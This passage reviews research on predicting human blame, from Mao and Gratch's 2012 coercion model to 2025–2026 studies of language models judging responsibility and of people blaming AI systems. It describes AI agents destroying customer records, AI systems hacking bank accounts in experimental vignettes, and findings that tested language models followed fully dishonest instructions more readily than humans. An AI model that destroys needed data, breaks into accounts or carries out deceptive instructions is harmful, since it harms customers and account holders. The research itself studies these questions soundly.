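Later researchers have built models that predict amounts of blame directly. In *Inference from social evaluation* (2025), Davis, Allen and colleagues point out that theories such as Shaver's and Weiner's do not make fine-grained predictions about how responsible people will hold someone. In one of their experiments, 59 people rated how much each of three fishermen was to blame for the group having fewer fish to sell than it could have had. Each fisherman had to choose, without communicating with the others, whether to fish or to clear a blocked road. The researchers predicted blame from how far a fisherman's choice departed from what he should have done and from how close the choice came to changing the result, using Chockler and Halpern's formula to measure the closeness. The combined predictions correlated at 0.83 with people's average ratings, compared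 with 0.77 for the quality of the choice alone and 0.73 for the formula alone. So the formula helps predict blame when people can give graded answers. But the fishermen had no superiors giving them orders, so the experiment did not test how coercion affects blame.

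## What does the model imply for machines?

A machine can judge an event or take part in it. Mao and Gratch's program judged events, but someone had to translate each story into logical notation first. A large language model can read the story directly, and researchers can measure how well its judgments match people's. Responsibility is harder to assign when a machine did the harm, because the answer depends on whether ideas such as intention and coercion apply to machines.

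### Language models as judges

In October 2026, Mao's group in Beijing put 7,639 questions to 32 language models, counting English and Chinese versions separately (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026, *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*). Each question describes a harmful event and asks how responsible one person is for it, or how much blame that person deserves. The possible answers are high, medium, low and no. Most questions use variations on classic cases from attribution research, such as one in which a superior orders a gunman to fire and a pedestrian is injured. The rest use disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, rewritten as short neutral stories.

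Two social psychologists independently answered all 8,800 original questions, and the researchers kept only the 86.8% to which both gave the same answer.

Grok-4.3 agreed with the experts most often, on 58.00% of questions. That is well below the rate at which the two experts agreed with each other, even though the questions they disagreed about had already been removed. The average model did much worse, scoring 43.10% on responsibility, where always giving the most common answer would score 40.93%. Grok-4.3 also came closest to the experts' ordering of the people in each story, with an average rank correlation of 0.627, where 1 would be a perfect match.

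The researchers did not test the strongest models of late 2026. For example, they used the lighter models Claude Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic and Gemini 3.5 Flash from Google. Among the 23 open models, larger ones agreed with the experts more, so the strongest models would probably do better than 58%.

The models had particular trouble with chains of command. Grok-4.3's rank correlation for responsibility was 0.665 in stories where nobody was in charge of anyone else but 0.320 in stories with a chain of command, where no model exceeded 0.322. Mao and Gratch designed their coercion rules for such cases. In one story, a general orders a strike through a platoon leader and a soldier, and lets the platoon leader choose between two buildings. The platoon leader knows that workers are cleaning one of them and has it hit anyway. The 2012 algorithm would pass responsibility from the soldier to the platoon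 leader but not on to the general, because the general's order did not force the choice of building.

Yu and colleagues also looked for five factors from attribution theory (intention, voluntariness, foreknowledge, control and obligation) inside five models of at most 8 billion parameters. For each factor, they trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from a model's internal activity whether the factor was present in the story. The probes for intention and obligation did best, with accuracy approaching 90% in three of the models, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers then altered the internal activity in the direction each probe had learned. Altering the activity for intention or obligation shifted the models' answers as the theory predicts more consistently than altering it for the other factors did.

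These models contain information about intention and obligation that can affect their answers, but neither factor is quite what Mao and Gratch meant in 2012. In the new study, "intention" is whether a person meant to do the act, while the 2012 model grades blame by whether the person meant the outcome. The new study uses "obligation" for a duty to prevent harm. The 2012 model has no such duty and uses the word for a subordinate's duty to obey.

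Yu and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their study. Finding information in a model with a probe does not show that the model reasons as a person would. The study treats the answers two experts agreed on as correct, and dropping the questions they disagreed on may have left the easier ones. The real disputes all come from one online community, and translating them into Chinese does not make them culturally broader. The study covers only harmful outcomes, so credit remains untested, as it was in the earlier experiments. The researchers warn against using the models' answers to decide real cases in court, at work or in insurance.

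### A rule based on the 2012 model

The researchers compared the language models with several simpler methods, one of which was a rule inspired by Mao and Gratch's 2012 model. It had a large advantage, because the researchers gave it the correct values of the five factors, while the language models had to work them out from the story. It still did worse on responsibility than always giving the commonest answer, although it did much better on blame:

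| Method | Responsibility, all stories | Blame, all stories | Responsibility, chains of command | Blame, chains of command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule inspired by the 2012 model | 33.52% | 46.91% | 17.25% | 50.00% |
| Always the commonest answer | 40.93% | about 31% | 34.50% | 32.18% |
| Grok-4.3 | 55.97% | 60.03% | 47.98% | 62.03% |

The rule is much simpler than the full model. It uses no dialogue or plan tree, and it evaluates each person separately, so it cannot pass responsibility from a coerced subordinate to whoever gave the order. It uses act intention instead of outcome intention. It also makes responsibility depend heavily on whether the person had the practical means to prevent the harm, which is not one of the 2012 model's four variables. Its 17.25% on chains of command is therefore weak evidence of how the full algorithm would perform on them.

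Missing information probably explains some of the rule's overall weakness on responsibility. The rule treats a missing value as a "no", and about 46% of the questions have no value for whether the person acted freely. Because the rule gives lower ratings to people who did not act freely, it probably rated many people lower only because this value was missing. That would reduce accuracy more on responsibility, where the experts answered "low" or "no" to 27% of the questions, than on blame, where they did so for 45%. It would not explain the result on chains of command, because the researchers set this value when they wrote each of those stories. In those stories, the rule may have lowered subordinates' ratings more readily than the experts did.

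A fair test would run the full 2012 program on these stories. Someone would first have to write a plan tree and a list of speech acts for each story, work that language models make unnecessary.

### When a software agent does the harm

Mao and Gratch wrote in 2012 that their model could help to assess the behaviour of a human user, a computer program or an agent. Because the model is descriptive, it only has to predict when people will blame a program, and Mao and Gratch did not argue that programs deserve blame. They gave no worked example of a person instructing a software agent, so the example below only illustrates how their rules would apply.

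Suppose a software agent looks after a small firm's computers, and the server is running out of space. The agent can either delete old customer records or compress them. Either option would free up space, but deletion would also destroy records that customers need for refunds.

In one version, the manager orders the agent to delete the records. The agent warns that customers will need them and suggests compressing them instead. The manager repeats the order, and the agent deletes them. This matches the lieutenant's argument with his sergeant. The agent had shown that it did not intend to delete anything, so its compliance is strong evidence of coercion. Deletion is a primitive action, so the order forced all its effects, and the manager becomes the primary responsible agent. If the program compares the two methods, the manager's grade is high, because they differ only in the lost records.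 If the program already has saving space recorded as the manager's only goal, the loss is a side effect and the grade is low.

In the other version, the manager says only "free up some space", and the agent chooses deletion. The order does not force the loss of the records, because every other way of freeing up space would preserve them, so the agent remains responsible. Its grade is high if its log shows that it considered compression and rejected it, and medium if there is no clear evidence of what it intended.

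In both cases, the model assigns no responsibility to the company that developed the agent, because the algorithm considers only those who performed an observed action, those with authority over it, and those whose earlier actions made it possible. Adding the agent's release to the plan as an earlier action would make the developer a secondary responsible agent. The developer could never be the primary one, because only coercion moves responsibility away from the performer, and the developer gave no order. A developer who had skipped a safety test would be even harder to include, because the model has no rule for negligence.

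### Can a user coerce an obedient system?

In the model, the manager who insisted on deletion bears the responsibility only because the agent's compliance counts as coerced. It is unclear what would count as psychological pressure on a system built to follow instructions.

A system built to obey could be seen as never free to refuse, which would make its user responsible for whatever he orders. But if building it to obey gives it a standing intention to do what its user asks, it could also be seen as willing. Under the model's rules, an order does not coerce a willing subordinate, so the system would be responsible for everything it does on command. In the example, the agent's warning helps to decide between these readings because it is evidence that the agent was unwilling. A system that deleted the records without comment would provide no such evidence.

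One can also treat the agent as a tool. The manager would then be the performer in both versions, with nobody to coerce. He would be responsible even when he left the method open, though his grade would be low if he did not intend to lose the records.

The model cannot be used to choose between these descriptions, because its user has to specify who counts as an agent and who has authority over whom. Other methods avoid the problem by leaving out coercion. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) extends Chockler and Halpern's approach and assigns responsibility by working out which agents' actions were critical to the outcome. That could help an engineer find a fault in a group of programs, but it is not meant to predict whom people would blame.

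### How people divide the blame

Recent experiments show how people treat cases much like the two versions of the server story. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked people in the UK and the US about a fictional theft from bank accounts. Sometimes a user told an AI system to make money by hacking the accounts, and sometimes the user asked it only to make money and the system chose hacking. In a later experiment, the AI system gave the instruction and the human did the hacking. Participants rated each party's blame from 0 to 100:

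| Who gave the instruction | What it specified | Who hacked the accounts | Blame for the instructor | Blame for the hacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Goal and method | AI system | 87 | 47 |
| User | Goal only | AI system | 50 | 74 |
| AI system | Goal and method | Human | 57 | 87 |
| AI system | Goal only | Human | 26 | 94 |

In all four cases, the 2012 algorithm would pick the party that participants blamed more, assuming that users have authority over AI systems and AI systems have none over people. This assumption matters most when the AI system tells a human to hack the accounts. If the system had authority over the human, the algorithm would excuse the human, whom participants blamed most. The assumption seems reasonable, but it has to be supplied to the model as an input.

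The algorithm is less accurate at predicting how much blame people assign. It assigns no blame to an AI system that follows an order to hack, but participants gave that system a blame rating of 47. It also assigns none to a user who leaves the method open, but participants gave that user 50. In the company study, too, people gave substantial blame to the character the model did not blame.

Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI system as less free than a human to depart from its instructions. They note that earlier research found that when both parties are human, people usually see the one who carries out the act as more of a cause than the one who instigated it. But in their own experiment, participants saw the user who ordered the hacking as more of a cause than the AI system that did it. This suggests that people treat an obedient system somewhat like a coerced subordinate, but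 excuse it only in part. None of the AI systems objected before complying, so the experiments do not show whether a warning would move more of the blame to the user. It may well, since people in the company study blamed the vice president less when she had objected.

Another experiment added the developer, who had either ignored the results of security tests or failed to run them. Participants saw the developer as a major cause in both cases. When the user had ordered the hacking, they rated the developer as about as much a cause as the user, though less blameworthy. When the AI system had chosen to hack, they rated the developer as about as much a cause as the system. Adding the developer lowered the ratings participants gave the user but hardly changed those they gave the AI system. The 2012 algorithm would not capture most of this, since it leaves the developer out or, at best, lists the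 developer as secondary.

Describing an AI system as two parts instead of one also affects how much people blame its user. In their last experiment, Carro and Lagnado split the system into a language model that planned the hack and a software tool that carried it out. When the user had specified only the goal, participants rated the tool's blame at 79, the language model's at 70, and the user's at 28. The user's rating was 50 when the system was a single unit. If the language model counts as the tool's superior, the algorithm would wrongly pass all the responsibility up to the language model.

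All five experiments used the same crime, and results from other studies vary. According to Carro and Lagnado's review, studies of self-driving cars found that people blame the system more than the human, while a 2025 study of healthcare found similar blame for both. *Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023) found that people regarded AI assistants as tools but still saw them as sharing responsibility with their users. People also gave active assistants more credit than blame. Mao and Gratch's single set of rules would not predict this difference.

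### Acting through an AI assistant

Gratch has since studied what people do when an AI system acts for them. *The power to harm* (Gratch and Fast, 2022) starts from research on organisations, which suggests that people who act through someone else show less concern for those affected, get less blame for ethical lapses and expect less retaliation. It also reviews studies in which people acting through AI agents likewise behaved less ethically and were more willing to deceive. *How AI Will Change the Workplace* (Gratch, 2023) reports that most people negotiate fairly and politely face to face, but are more likely to tell an AI assistant to use deception and emotional manipulation on their behalf.

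Later experiments suggest that the effect can be large and depends on how people give their instructions. *AI assistants encourage dishonesty* (Rahwan, 2025) summarises 13 experiments with more than 8,000 participants. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Tempted to cheat?* reports that only 5% of people cheated when they did the task themselves, but over 80% did when they could give a machine a vague goal such as "maximize profit". Fewer people cheated when they had to give the machine explicit rules, according to the Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty*. The language models tested, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and are now old, were also more willing than humans to follow fully dishonest instructions.

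Mao and Gratch's algorithm would let people who set vague goals escape blame. It checks what a superior intended only after finding that the superior coerced someone. A user who hopes that an agent will cheat, but asks it only to maximise profit, has not coerced it to cheat, so the algorithm assigns all the responsibility to the agent. People do blame such a user, though less than one who specifies the crime. Carro and Lagnado's participants gave the user a rating of 50 for setting only the goal and 87 for specifying the crime.

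The model therefore gets the direction of this effect on people's judgments roughly right but exaggerates its size. It would be a poor basis for deciding who *should* answer for an AI agent's actions, because people could reduce their blame by not saying what they wanted. Tomai and Forbus's rule about superiors who fail to discourage a harmful choice would partly fix this, but only for users who knew that the agent might do harm.
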